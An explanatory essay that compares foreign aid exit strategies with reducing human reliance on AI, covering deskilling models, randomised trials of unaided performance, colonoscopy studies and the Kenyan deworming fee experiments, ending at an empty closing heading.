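# Lessons from foreign aid phase-outs for reducing human reliance on AI

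## How aid exits compare with reducing reliance on AI

Foreign aid is money, goods or expertise that a government or charity supplies to people in another country. Most aid comes through programmes with an end date, and aid agencies have long worried about what happens afterwards, such as whether a clinic will still have medicines or whether anyone will repair a well. That worry led to a practical literature on exit strategies, which are explicit plans for withdrawing support while keeping the benefits it produced.

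People who use artificial intelligence (AI) for work they could do themselves, or would once have had to learn, face a similar problem. A doctor or a programmer may perform well with an AI system and badly without it. Someone then has to decide whether that matters and, if it does, how to preserve or restore the unaided ability. Aid agencies have tried many times to end help without causing a collapse. The more alike the two kinds of help are, the more of the agencies' experience applies to AI.

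### How an aid programme works

The donor provides the money. For example, the US Congress appropriated $66.1 billion for foreign assistance in the 2023 fiscal year. The US Agency for International Development (USAID), the lead agency for nonmilitary aid, closed in July 2025, the Stanford Social Innovation Review reported.

Donors seldom do the work themselves. The Congressional Research Service reports in *Foreign Assistance* (2024) that USAID passed most of its money to implementing partners, outside organisations that carry out projects under contracts or grants. Between 2013 and 2022 USAID committed $181.5 billion to projects, including $109.8 billion for those carried out by nongovernmental organisations (a category in which the Service includes private firms). The recipient government may be a partner in the work or may be expected to take it over later. Few governments received American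 money directly for their own budgets. The beneficiaries are the people who eat the food or visit the clinic.

An aid project has a set objective, time frame, budget and area. *Program Graduation and Exit Strategies* (Rogers and Macías, 2004) describes a typical five-year cycle in American food aid. Staff spend the first two or three years learning which activities work and who could continue them. They settle the exit benchmarks by the midterm evaluation and leave over the final two years. Funding sets the end date, which may not match the need. *What We Know About Exit Strategies* (Gardner, Greenblott and Joubert, 2005) is guidance for C-SAFE, a group of charities distributing food in southern Africa. It notes that harvest is the obvious time to stop handing out food, but the donor's fiscal year may not allow it.

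### Phase-down, phase-out and phase-over

Phase-down means gradually reducing the amount of support. C-SAFE began in early 2003 with general food distribution during a drought. It cut the amount of food each year and moved to rations for particular groups and to food as an incentive for building assets such as gardens.

Phase-out means ending support without another body taking over the work. It suits changes that last without further input. In Lesotho, C-SAFE ran a nine-month gardening course and offered a food ration as an incentive to take part. Each household was supposed to finish the course with a working garden, so nobody needed to take over the programme. Gardner and colleagues concede that this kind of self-sufficiency usually takes longer than one project to achieve, and that high rates of HIV made it harder still.

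In a phase-over, an aid organization transfers responsibility for its work to a local body, such as a government. In Zambia, the charity World Vision trained nutrition support groups to monitor young children's growth and raise vegetables. The groups could sell their surplus to fund other activities, and they learned to write funding proposals. They were still taking over the work when Gardner and colleagues described them, so the case illustrates how a phase-over can be designed but doesn't show that the service lasted.

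Phase-down normally leads into phase-out or phase-over. The choice between them depends on whether something has to continue after the agency leaves. Many programmes need both. For example, an agency can stop building wells, but somebody has to maintain the ones it built. Rogers and Macías warn against choosing phase-out merely because the time or money for a proper handover has run out.

In their account a written exit plan has six parts:

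- the exit approach for each component of the programme;
- the criteria for leaving;
- measurable benchmarks of progress towards those criteria;
- a timeline, with some flexibility;
- the steps to take, and who is responsible for each;
- regular assessment, so that staff can change the plan if it is failing.

Criteria are easy to confuse with benchmarks, which make them measurable. Suppose a project has trained volunteer health workers and wants the health ministry to take them on. One criterion might be that the ministry can supervise and supply them. Rogers and Macías offer benchmarks for this, such as at least half of the workers having had a supervisory visit from the government clinic in the past six months, and the workers having reported no shortage of supplies for a year.

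They prefer benchmarks of this sort to targets for impact, such as a fall in child malnutrition, because an impact target may be out of reach by the deadline and because a community that knows success will end the food aid has less reason to succeed. Rogers and Macías consider a return visit at a fixed time after the exit the only rigorous way to learn whether it worked, and they report that such visits were rare.

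### Reliance on AI and the loss of skill

Reliance on AI is the behaviour of accepting an AI system's output or handing it a task. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes reliance from trust, which is a state of mind. For example, someone short of time may rely on a system without trusting it much.

Overreliance means relying on a system more than its abilities warrant, as when a programmer accepts AI-written code with a security flaw she had the expertise to catch. Ibrahim and colleagues distinguish this from overdependence, in which a person repeatedly substitutes the system for her own judgement and learning. Either can arise without the other. A careful user might catch every error in an AI's drafts and still, after a few years, struggle to write a draft without AI.

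Overdependence is closer to what aid agencies worry about, because it builds up over time and becomes visible when the help stops. Dependence itself is not necessarily a problem. *Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors* (2026), a study of software engineers, treats it as a functional adaptation, in which people make a useful tool part of their routine.

Deskilling is the loss of a skill through disuse while something else does the task. In *AI as Teammate*, Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues (2026) distinguish it from never-skilling, where the skill doesn't form because AI did the work during training. *AI In Dental Education* gives the example of a student who qualifies without learning to reason through a radiograph or a treatment plan because AI has repeatedly done that thinking. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) explains that the field evidence for deskilling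 is contested. Tsim and colleagues know of no direct evidence for never-skilling among clinical trainees.

A person who still has a skill needs enough practice to keep it. If the skill has declined, Tsim and colleagues think restoring it is straightforward in principle, because it means resuming the practice that AI displaced, and earlier assessments can show how far the person has slipped. Someone who never acquired the skill has no earlier level to return to and needs teaching.

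In the aid examples above, people seem to have been learning new skills more than regaining old ones. The Lesotho households were learning to garden, and the Zambian groups were learning to monitor children's growth. Aid experience may therefore be a better guide to building an ability than to recovering a lost one.

### What corresponds to what

No published work appears to compare aid exits directly with reducing reliance on AI, but some writing covers related subjects. Springfield Centre's *From Aid to AId* (2025) disputes a newspaper article's claim that AI will replace aid, arguing that AI depends on the institutions it would supposedly bypass. *AI Language Models Could Both Help and Harm Equity in Marine Policymaking* (2024) warns that developing states might consult a chatbot about a marine treaty instead of building their own expertise, and that richer states might use the chatbot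 as an excuse to cut assistance. The Intelligence Curse, an online essay, likens AI to the resource curse, the tendency of states with income from natural resources to do less for ordinary citizens than economically diverse states do. None of these works deals with exits, so the comparisons below are inferences.

| In an aid programme | In the use of AI | Basis of the match |
|---|---|---|
| Donor | AI provider | Supplies the help and can change or end it |
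| Recipient | User | Has to manage if the help stops |
| Recipient's budget | User's working time | Bears the cost of doing the work unaided |
| Handover | Unaided work | Tests whether the ability is really there |

The least obvious parallel is between budget and working time. When a donor stops buying medicines, somebody else has to pay for them. An analyst who stops using AI to draft reports will take longer to write them. An employer who wants staff to keep a skill therefore has to leave time for it in the working week, much as a ministry that takes over a clinic has to find money to run it.

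At least one AI proposal already aims for something like a handover. *AI as Relational Translator* (2026) outlines a system to help people understand one another across cultures. The system would favor teaching principles over supplying solutions and would reduce its help over time, and its designers would consider it a success if users outgrew it. This aim does not establish that users would in fact outgrow it.

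The table has no row for the implementing organisation because AI use often has no equivalent. An aid project has staff whose job can include planning the exit, but nobody does this for a person with a chatbot subscription. A school or an employer could take on that role.

### Where the comparison weakens

**An aid exit ends the donor's help, but AI may remain available after people reduce their reliance on it.** ICAI's *When aid relationships change*, a review by the British aid watchdog, gives the usual grounds on which donors closed a country programme: the country had reached middle-income status, other donors were better placed to help, or the country was no longer a priority on efficiency grounds. Oxfam's *Rough Guide to Exit Strategies* (2023) adds that funding may run out sooner than planned.

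A person who decides to write without AI, by contrast, has to turn down help that is still available. Rogers and Macías feared that communities would stop preparing for an exit if the deadline kept moving, and with AI there may be no deadline at all. But a user who gets into difficulty can go back to the AI, while a village may find that the agency has closed its office. AI services can also disappear or change their terms, which is the most direct parallel with aid. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) warns that deep reliance puts users at risk unless developers commit to maintaining the service on fair terms.

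**Unlike most aid recipients, AI users often pay for the help they get.** A separate Congressional Research Service overview, also titled *Foreign Assistance*, notes that American aid in recent decades has come almost entirely as grants. A donor saves money by leaving, but an AI company that charges by the month or by usage loses money when its customers need it less, so it has a commercial reason to avoid an exit. However, a paying customer can switch to a product that teaches more and does less, whereas a village rarely gets to choose its donor. The buyer may also not be the user, as when a firm pays for a system and its junior staff stop learning.

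**States and individual minds lose ability in different ways.** People lose it by forgetting. *The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) includes this in a mathematical model of human capability and delegation to AI. Its assumptions are that learning requires both existing capability and practice, and that disuse causes forgetting.

Aid can also create dependence by weakening institutions, according to *Aid Dependence Reconsidered* (Azam, Devarajan and O'Connell, 1999). Aid helps in the short run, but if it undermines institutional development, the country needs more aid later. In the paper's model, a country can settle into either low aid with strong institutions or high aid with weak institutions, and the second outcome is possible even when donors and recipients both fully foresee the damage. Semafor's opinion article *Why ending aid dependency is an opportunity for Africa* grants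 that health improved greatly during the aid era, but argues that aid kept states' ability to deliver services from growing alongside their politics and institutions of accountability.

Practice might restore a radiologist's skill at reading scans but do nothing for a ministry that has no budget or isn't accountable to voters. Organisations that use AI fall somewhere between these two cases. Ibrahim and colleagues write that the possible long-term effects in medicine include a decline in individual doctors' diagnostic abilities and the restructuring of whole departments around AI. A hospital in that position would have to rebuild its training and staffing as well as its doctors' skills. The comparison with aid is probably strongest for organisations like this and weakest for a person using a chatbot on their own.

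**AI may do the task better than any person.** Donors hand over aid work in the hope that the local body will in time do it well enough. When the handover is from AI to people, that hope is misplaced for some tasks. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* (Greengrass, 2026) cites experiments in which a language model outperformed physicians at diagnosis, including on emergency-department cases. It also cites randomised studies in which strong models did not necessarily improve the decisions of the physicians who used them, so an AI's better performance does not settle how to divide the work between it and people.

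*Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) describes a trade-off in keeping workers engaged when they perform worse than the AI. Output falls now, but the workers build skill by doing the job. A clinic may also get worse for a while after an aid agency hands it over, but the agency can hope the dip will pass. Where AI stays ahead, output falls every time a person practises, so an employer needs a lasting reason to accept the loss, such as the chance that the system will fail.

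Sometimes there may be no such reason. Tsim and colleagues relay the example of surgeons who trained after keyhole surgery became widespread. These surgeons never learned to operate without it and, on this account, do not need to. The example is debatable, because surgeons sometimes have to switch to open surgery when a keyhole operation runs into trouble.

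## Measuring whether help has weakened unaided ability

A person or organisation can perform well with help for years while their ability to do the work alone grows, stays the same or declines. Results achieved with help don't show which of these has happened. To find out, somebody has to measure unaided performance, meaning how well the work is done without help, and estimate what it would have been if the help had never come.

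Two formal models, one of aid and one of AI, describe how help could weaken unaided ability. They suggest what a test should look for, but they don't prove that help has this effect.

### A model of aid and institutions

Azam and colleagues built their model around tax collection. A government pays for its spending, g, from its own revenue, r, and from aid, a, so g = r + a. Governments get better at collecting tax by doing it. The model therefore tracks accumulated experience, R, which grows with the revenue collected and decays at a rate α:

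dR/dt = r − αR

The inefficiency of taxation, θ, equals 1/R, so an experienced government raises money at a lower cost to its economy. When aid replaces revenue, the government gets less of the practice that would have made future revenue cheaper to collect.

The recipient's net benefit is

S = Bg − g²/2 − θr − r²/2

The first two terms are the value of public spending (B sets the value of the first unit) and the last two are the cost of raising revenue. An imaginary planner chooses aid over time to maximise the discounted value of βS − a, where β is the weight on the recipient's welfare and a is what the aid costs the donor.

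In a steady state, new revenue exactly makes up for fading experience. Combining that condition with the planner's best choice gives

r² − r/β + αδ/(α + δ) = 0

where δ is the rate at which the planner discounts the future. If experience fades slowly enough, the equation has two solutions. These are the low-aid and high-aid outcomes from the previous section, and the low-aid one has the larger r. To illustrate with made-up values, let β = 1, B = 2 and α = δ = 0.1. Total spending is then 1 in both states, but the government raises about 0.95 of it in one state and 0.05 in the other.

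An evaluator who inspected only clinics and schools could not tell a nearly self-sufficient government from one that had almost stopped collecting tax, because spending on public services is the same in both cases.

The planner does better in the low-aid state, but even a planner with foresight may not reach it, because the planner may underestimate how much the government could eventually learn. If the planner ignores learning altogether, the outcome depends on where the government starts. With the same made-up values, a government that starts with R below about 1.13 collects too little to replace the experience it is losing, and aid eventually pays for all of its spending. A government that starts just above that level keeps improving until it raises almost 90% of what it spends.

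A drop in performance when help stops is weak evidence that the help did harm. In the model, cutting aid hurts at first even when it is the right decision, because the government must raise more revenue at once and the benefits of learning come later. Azam and colleagues write that all recipients are dependent in the sense that a substantial cut would hurt. Dependence is harmful when a government is less capable than it would have become with less aid.

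These results depend on strong assumptions: all aid goes to the government, practice is the only way to improve, and a single planner makes the decisions. Azam and colleagues did not fit the model to data, but they report aid figures consistent with two outcomes. Across 34 countries in sub-Saharan Africa, median aid rose from 3% of national income in the 1960s to about 15% in the 1990s. Across seven fast-growing Asian economies, it fell from about 1% to almost nothing. But countries that grow fast need less aid anyway, so the figures don't show that aid weakened institutions.

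### A model of AI and human ability

Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues (2026), in *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, describe a person with two abilities. Fluid intelligence, X, is reasoning in unfamiliar situations, and crystallised intelligence, Y, is accumulated knowledge and skill. Each ability fades at its own rate and is supported by the other. In simplified notation:

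dX/dt = m₁ − d₁X + s₁Y

dY/dt = m₂ − d₂Y + s₂X

The m terms are constant inputs, the d terms are rates of fading, and the s terms measure how much one ability supports the other. Without AI, the two abilities settle at about 88 and 105 on an IQ-style scale. Jolakoski and colleagues chose these values to resemble normal ageing.

In the model, AI changes the d and s terms. Each change equals a chosen maximum multiplied by H = q⁴/(1 + q⁴), where q is the AI's capability relative to the person's. H is about 0.08 at the paper's reference point, where AI capability is 54% of the human level, and would be 0.5 if the two were equal. More capable AI therefore has a larger effect, but whether that effect is good or bad depends on the signs of the chosen maximums.

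The paper's main example combines a harm with a benefit. AI makes fluid reasoning fade faster, by an amount n, and also helps people turn reasoning into lasting knowledge, by an amount p. Both are relative to the normal size of the term they change. There are three possible outcomes:

- if p is less than n, both abilities end up lower than they would have been without AI;
- if p is between n and about 1.89n, knowledge rises but reasoning falls;
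- if p is more than about 1.89n, both rise, because the extra knowledge supports reasoning by more than AI weakens it.

The figure of 1.89 is d₁d₂/(s₁s₂), so it depends on the values chosen for normal ageing.

Unaided ability can also reach a tipping point. If AI weakens the contribution of reasoning to knowledge strongly enough, then once AI capability passes a threshold, ability keeps falling instead of settling at a lower level. As AI capability approaches that threshold, ability recovers more slowly from small setbacks.

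Jolakoski and colleagues tried a range of values for AI's effects in their model instead of estimating them from data. They know of no multi-year record of human ability under sustained AI use from which to estimate them. They also model a single average person and assume that human and machine ability can be measured on the same scale. Researchers can use the model to work out what would follow from a given effect, but they need experiments to find the effect itself.

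In the aid model, help always does some harm because more help means less practice, while in the AI model, help can leave people better or worse at working alone. If the aid model carries over to AI, people whose skills are weak when they start using it should be at greatest risk. This is an inference, and the evidence so far doesn't settle it.

### Trials with a test straight after AI use

Little of the evidence comes from technical AI research. *Brainrot* (Chalkidis and Søgaard, 2026) ran a keyword search of titles and abstracts from leading AI conferences and found no papers on deskilling.

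*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised trials with 1,222 people recruited online. In each trial, one group had an AI assistant, GPT-5, for a series of problems and then lost it without warning, while a control group did the same problems alone. Everyone then did the same three final problems unaided. Pay didn't depend on correct answers and skipping carried no penalty, so the researchers treated a skipped problem as a sign of giving up.

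| Trial | People analysed | Solved after AI | Solved by controls | Skipped after AI | Skipped by controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first | 305 | 0.57 | 0.74 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Fractions, second | 585 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Reading | 168 | 0.76 | 0.89 | 0.08 | 0.01 |

The first trial had a selection problem. The researchers left out people who solved fewer than 3 of the 12 practice problems, to make sure everyone remaining could do basic fractions. But someone in the AI group could reach 3 by copying the assistant's answers. Together with a simple attention check, the rule removed 43 of 163 controls and only 6 of 191 AI users, so the remaining controls were probably better at fractions to begin with than the remaining AI users.

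In the second trial, everyone did three easy problems unaided before the AI appeared, and the researchers used those results to decide whom to exclude. The share excluded was then similar in both groups, at about 12% to 13%. The researchers also gave the controls a sidebar of worked solutions and removed it before the test, so that both groups saw the screen change. The gap in solve rates shrank from 17 percentage points to 6 but was still statistically significant (p = 0.019). The difference in skipping was not (p = 0.24). The second trial is the better guide to the size of the effect on fractions.

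The reading trial used five practice questions for the SAT, an American university admissions test. The gap in solve rates was 13 points, and the difference in skipping was significant. The researchers counted any answer given in under five seconds as a skip, since nobody could have read the passage in that time. They screened people with only one question, so it is less certain than in the second fractions trial that the groups started at the same level.

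A gap between the groups doesn't necessarily mean that the AI users lost ability. In the second trial, the controls had just worked through 11 problems on their own, and people get better at fractions with practice, so some of the gap may come from what the controls learned. The sessions also lasted only about 15 minutes, and the test came immediately afterwards. Liu and colleagues say they don't know whether the effect lasts for hours or days, or whether it builds up with daily use.

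AI users in the second trial also reported how they had used the assistant. The 61% who mainly asked for answers later solved 65% of the test problems, while the 27% who asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as the controls. Participants chose how to use the assistant, so this difference doesn't show that asking for hints preserves unaided ability. Those who asked for hints may have been more interested in the problems, or better at them in ways that three easy questions could not detect.

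The remaining 12% give a reason to suspect this. They said they had not used the AI at all, yet they solved 89% of the test problems, compared with 77% for the controls, who never had it. Access to an AI they didn't use can hardly have made them better than the controls. The difference may be partly due to chance, since the group had only 37 people, but it may also reflect the kind of person who ignores an AI assistant. A causal answer needs a trial that assigns people to different kinds of help, as some trials of AI tutors have done.

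### Learning a new skill with AI

Liu's participants could already do basic fractions, whereas Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied people learning something new, as the aid recipients in the earlier examples seem to have been. They recruited 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a Python library for writing programs that do several things at once. The programmers spent up to 35 minutes on two tasks, and a randomly chosen half had an AI assistant. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

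The AI group scored significantly lower on a 27-point quiz, by 4.15 points (p = 0.010), or about 15 percentage points (the paper gives 17%). The AI group was not significantly faster on average, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. But everyone in the AI group finished both tasks, while four of the 26 controls did not.

The gap was widest on debugging questions, which ask people to find and diagnose errors in code. The control group had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them alone. Programmers also need debugging skills to check code written by AI, so this weakness would make it harder for them to supervise the tool that may have caused it.

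The control group scored higher at every level of general programming experience. This result doesn't test the idea from the aid model that people who start out weak may fare worst, because all the participants were beginners at Trio.

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six patterns. Four people who handed all the coding to the AI finished fastest, in 19.5 minutes on average, and scored 39% on the quiz. Seven who asked only conceptual questions took 22 minutes and scored 65%. Four who repeatedly asked the AI to fix or check their code were the slowest and had the lowest average score, 24%. The comparison is weak because the groups are tiny and, as in Liu's comparison of answers and hints, people chose how to use the AI.

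In Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies, 35% of the no-AI group on the first recruitment platform used AI anyway, and about 25% still did so after being warned. The researchers moved to another platform, where screen recordings let them confirm that nobody was cheating. Liu and colleagues asked people not to use outside help during the unaided problems, but a request may not be enough.

### Doctors who already had the skill

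The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. The usual measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) uses past records from four Polish centres that introduced AI detection in late 2021. The centres used the AI on some days and not others, so the same doctors kept doing unaided examinations. Their unaided detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 examinations) in the three months before AI arrived to 22.4% (145 of 648) in the three months after, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age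 and sex.

The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so this would be deskilling rather than a failure to learn. But the study was observational and had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so other changes that winter could have affected the result. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, lists time trends, a different mix of patients and the season as possible explanations.

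One large change came in January 2022, when Poland suspended its bowel screening programme and the centres used the spare capacity to see patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this may have affected the result.

Detection with AI switched on was 25.3%, below the 28.4% the doctors had achieved before they had AI, although the difference was not significant after adjustment. If the doctors had lost only some unaided skill, a helpful AI might have made up for it. Either the loss was larger than the AI's benefit, or something about the patients or the workload had lowered detection in general. It is unclear from the data which explanation is right.

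A longer study found no decline. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed one centre from 2021 to 2023, with AI in half of its examination rooms. It compared 4,712 examinations, pairing patients with similar characteristics. Doctors whose detection rate was at least 25% before the centre installed AI got better at unaided examinations over the three years, while those who started below 25% showed no significant change.

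That study has weaknesses too. It covered 53 doctors and was not randomised, according to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026). An accompanying editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, points out that the study involved a single centre, included no beginners, and had developers of the AI system on its team. A wider review, *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, calls the evidence on deskilling inconsistent and cites a prospective trial that found neither improvement nor decline.

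The two colonoscopy studies also differ on who is at risk. In Okumura's study the stronger doctors gained most, which fits the aid model's prediction that a stronger starting position helps. In Poland the two centres that started with higher detection rates had the larger falls. Budzyń and colleagues note that this could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones. The studies do not settle whether AI detection weakens experienced doctors' skill.

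In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026) followed 67 people for a month as they judged whether news items were real or fake. In each session, people judged some items alone, discussed items with an AI, and then judged new ones alone. They did 21% better with the AI, but their accuracy in the unaided test after the discussion was 15.3% lower in week 4 than at the start of the study.

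However, unaided accuracy before the discussion didn't change significantly over the month, and a lasting loss of skill should have lowered it too. So the decline may come from something that happens during a session, such as tiredness or a habit of waiting for the AI's verdict. All 67 people used the AI, so we can't tell whether people without it would also have declined.

### A procedure for testing unaided ability

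No study above has every feature of a good test, but a new study could combine their strengths. Suppose a law firm is about to give 40 junior lawyers an AI system for reviewing contracts and wants to know whether they will get worse at reviewing them without it.

**A firm needs a baseline from before AI use begins.** The lawyers review several contracts unaided, and the firm records how many planted errors each lawyer finds. If the firm needs to exclude anyone from the analysis, it should decide using only these results, because later ones may reflect the AI's ability. A firm that already uses AI can't take this baseline. It could look for old work that lawyers did without AI, but those tasks will rarely match the ones in later tests.

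The firm needs several sets of contracts of similar difficulty, and it should vary which set each lawyer sees first. Otherwise a harder second set would look like lost skill. The tasks should test what the lawyers will still have to do. Shen and Tamkin left code-writing out of their quiz because AI or a web search can easily correct syntax errors. They tested whether people could read code, find errors and understand the concepts. Someone also has to supervise the test or record screens to make sure nobody uses AI.

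Ordinary records can sometimes replace a special test. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, a prospective trial, measures the share of examinations in which the doctor finds a polyp of at least 5 mm, a measure Norway's endoscopy registry already uses.

**A comparison group shows how unaided skill would have changed without AI.** The firm could choose 20 lawyers at random to get the AI now and give it to the other 20 in six months. It has to randomise people rather than tasks. The Polish centres took part in a trial that randomised patients to AI or unaided examinations according to the date. That design fairly tests whether AI finds more adenomas, but it exposed every doctor to AI, so there were no unexposed doctors to compare them with.

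The effect of the AI is then

(change in unaided score among AI users) − (change in unaided score in the comparison group)

If both groups of lawyers find 70% of errors at the start, and six months later the AI users find 66% unaided and the comparison group finds 74%, the effect is −4 − 4 = −8 percentage points. Half of it is a fall from the AI users' earlier level, and half is improvement they missed. If they had stayed at 70%, they would not have lost skill but would still have learned more slowly, which matters for junior staff. Part of the comparison group's improvement may come from having taken the test before, but both groups have had that advantage, so the subtraction should remove most of it.

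The firm should repeat the test some weeks later with new contracts, because a test given minutes after the firm removes the AI may pick up surprise or a habit of expecting quick answers. If the gap closes without extra practice, it was probably a short-lived effect of the switch to working without the AI. Another reason to wait is that evaluators of foreign aid have found that success at the time of exit does not predict lasting benefit.

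**Giving up is worth measuring separately.** A lawyer who leaves a clause unread and one who reads it and misses the error get the same score, but they may need different help. The firm can record which clauses each lawyer attempted and how long they spent. Going by the published averages in Liu's first trial, AI users solved about 71% of the problems they attempted and controls about 83%. Skipping therefore doesn't explain the whole gap, although people may have skipped the problems they found hardest. People who give up on an online quiz with fixed pay might persist with a client's contract, where the stakes are higher.

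Results like these are more reliable for groups than for individuals. If a doctor's true detection rate falls from 28.4% to 22.4%, and she does 100 unaided examinations before the fall and 100 after, the standard error of the measured change is about 6 percentage points. That is as large as the fall, so her figures could easily show no decline or one twice as big. An employer can use the test to decide whether a team needs more unaided practice, but would need far more data to conclude that one person had lost the skill.

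## Deciding which reliance should end

A test can show that people do worse without help, but not whether they should learn to manage without it. A law firm might find that its junior lawyers have become worse at reviewing contracts without AI and reasonably decide to accept that. Donors face a similar choice when they decide whether to work towards ending a programme.

### Two positions on ending aid

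On his first day as head of USAID in August 2017, Mark Green told staff that the purpose of foreign assistance should be "ending its need to exist", though he added that this was a long way off in some places, according to KAXE's *5 Quotes From The Head Of USAID On His First Day* (2017). Devex's *USAID chief Mark Green's first day at the office* reports that he wanted the agency to measure its success by progress towards that goal.

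Green gives his reasons in the Wilson Center's *An American Approach to Foreign Assistance* (2025). He and his wife taught at a village school in Kenya, where students asked for help with books or for extra lessons but never for money. He thinks too many aid programmes unintentionally patronise people by treating them as helpless. He wanted countries that received aid to become partners and, ideally, donors.

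In *The Illusion of Sustainability* (2007), the economists Michael Kremer and Edward Miguel argue that some services need outside money indefinitely. They dispute the belief that a donor can pay to start a service and local volunteers will then keep it going. In one Kenyan water project, donors stopped paying for well maintenance and trained local committees to do it instead. Ten years later, 43% of the wells were useless. Kremer and Miguel would prefer that donors test projects rigorously, pick the few with high returns and keep paying for them.

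The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because Green was talking about whole countries, while Kremer and Miguel were talking about single services. A country might need help with one disease for decades while it outgrows aid for everything else. Countries also vary widely in how close they are to Green's goal. According to an essay from the Center for Global Development, aid in 2021 was less than 0.25% of income in middle-income countries. In low-income countries, aid and other official finance equalled 62% of investment in fixed capital.

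Green disagrees with Kremer and Miguel about how to judge a single programme. Gomez Agou, an economist at Harvard, has recently put forward a version of Green's view that he calls the sovereignty test. A programme passes if, when it ends, the country will be able to do more on its own than it could before. A programme that only hands out pills would probably fail this test. Kremer and Miguel would fund it anyway if the pills did enough good and nobody else would pay for them.

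### The Kenyan deworming experiments

Their evidence comes from a programme against intestinal worms. The drugs kill worms but do not prevent reinfection, so children need treatment twice a year indefinitely. The Dutch charity ICS Africa treated pupils at 75 primary schools in Busia, a farming district in western Kenya where over 90% of pupils had worms. It waived its usual rule that recipients share the cost, but planned to introduce fees later.

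In 2001 the charity began charging families at 25 schools, chosen at random from 50 that had already had two or three years of free treatment. The fee averaged slightly more than $0.30 per child, about a fifth of what the treatment cost. In the schools that charged, 19% of households took the drugs, compared with 75% where treatment was still free.

The size of the fee made little difference to take-up. ICS Africa charged per family, so parents with several children at the school paid less per child, but their take-up fell too. Sicker pupils were no more likely to pay, so the fee did not direct the drugs to the children who needed them most.

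The fee also raised very little. On Kremer and Miguel's figures, $1,000 of public money would treat about 677 children if treatment were free, or 728 if families paid a fee. Families would pay about $218 in total, which is $4.26 for each of the 51 extra children treated, compared with the $1.48 it costs to treat a child for free.

ICS Africa also taught pupils to avoid worms by washing, wearing shoes and staying out of infected water. Teachers had a day's training and the charity's staff gave lectures. This cost at least $0.44 per pupil per year, close to the $0.49 a Tanzanian programme spent on buying and delivering the drugs. After a year, 24% of pupils at the schools with lessons wore shoes, compared with 26% at schools still waiting for the programme, and the groups were equally clean. Older girls, who had the lessons but not the drugs, didn't change their behaviour either, which suggests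 that pupils weren't ignoring the advice just because the drugs made them feel safe.

A temporary subsidy could still have lasting effects if people copied their neighbours. To test this, the researchers asked parents whom they talked to and which schools those people's children attended. The schools that got the drugs early were chosen at random, so some parents knew more people with experience of the treatment by chance. Each additional contact with children at an early school made a parent's own children 3.1 percentage points *less* likely to take the drugs. Parents with more of these contacts were also more likely to call the drugs ineffective, perhaps because they had heard how soon the worms came back.

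Asking pupils for a commitment didn't make them more likely to take the drugs. Staff asked a random group whether they planned to take them, and 98% said yes. The pupils who were asked were then about one percentage point less likely to take the drugs than those who weren't, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

The charity went back to free treatment at all 75 schools in 2002 and 2003 (Hamory, Miguel and colleagues, 2021, *Twenty-year economic impacts of deworming*).

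### Why benefits to other people matter

Treating one child also protects others, because that child spreads fewer worms. Kremer and Miguel put these benefits to other people at three quarters of the total. Let b be the benefit to the family, e the benefit to everyone else and c the cost of treatment. A family that considers only itself buys the drug if

b > c

but the treatment is worth providing if

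b + e > c

If three quarters of the benefit goes to others, e = 3b, and the second condition becomes 4b > c. When b is between c/4 and c, treatment is worth the money but families won't buy it. Suppose a treatment costs $1.50 and does $4 of good, $1 of it for the family. Considering only its own benefit, the family would be right to refuse, but the community would lose $2.50. Better information can't close this gap, and might widen it if families had overestimated their own benefit.

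Some parents probably also underestimated what deworming would do for their own child, which would be a second reason for a subsidy even if worms didn't spread. Most families refused a fee of about 30 cents, so they must have put a very low value on the drugs for their own children. Yet when Hamory and colleagues followed pupils from the same schools for 20 years, they found that those who had received two to three more years of deworming spent 14% more on consumption as adults and earned 13% more per hour. Part of that gain came from having treated schoolmates, and the study can't separate that part from the effect of a child's own treatment.

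Researchers disagree about how much good mass deworming does. *A positive consequence of the COVID-19 pandemic*, an article on tropical diseases, describes a series of reviews that found no average effect on nutrition or education, and a larger review that found children gained weight. The latest estimates of the weight gain are nearly identical, at 0.11 kg and 0.13 kg, but only the second is statistically distinguishable from zero. If the benefits are small, the case for paying for this drug indefinitely is weaker, but the reasoning about who benefits and who pays would still apply to other services.

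Temporary help sometimes leads people to continue on their own. In *Short-Run Subsidies and Long-Run Adoption of New Health Products*, Dupas (2014) offered Kenyan households an improved mosquito net at randomly assigned prices from nothing to $3.80. A year later, households in four of the six areas could buy another for $2.30. Those first offered a net for $0.75 or less were 7.2 percentage points more likely to buy than those offered higher prices, an increase of about half, because they had slept under the first net and learned that it was good.

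Dupas also points out that every school in the deworming trial that had to pay had already had free treatment, so nobody knows how many families would have paid if there had been a fee from the start. She suspects it would have been more than 19%, because families learned during the free years that the treatment wasn't worth its cost to them. If she is right, a free trial period makes an exit easier when people learn that they benefit themselves, but harder when they learn that most of the benefit goes to others.

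### What carries over to AI

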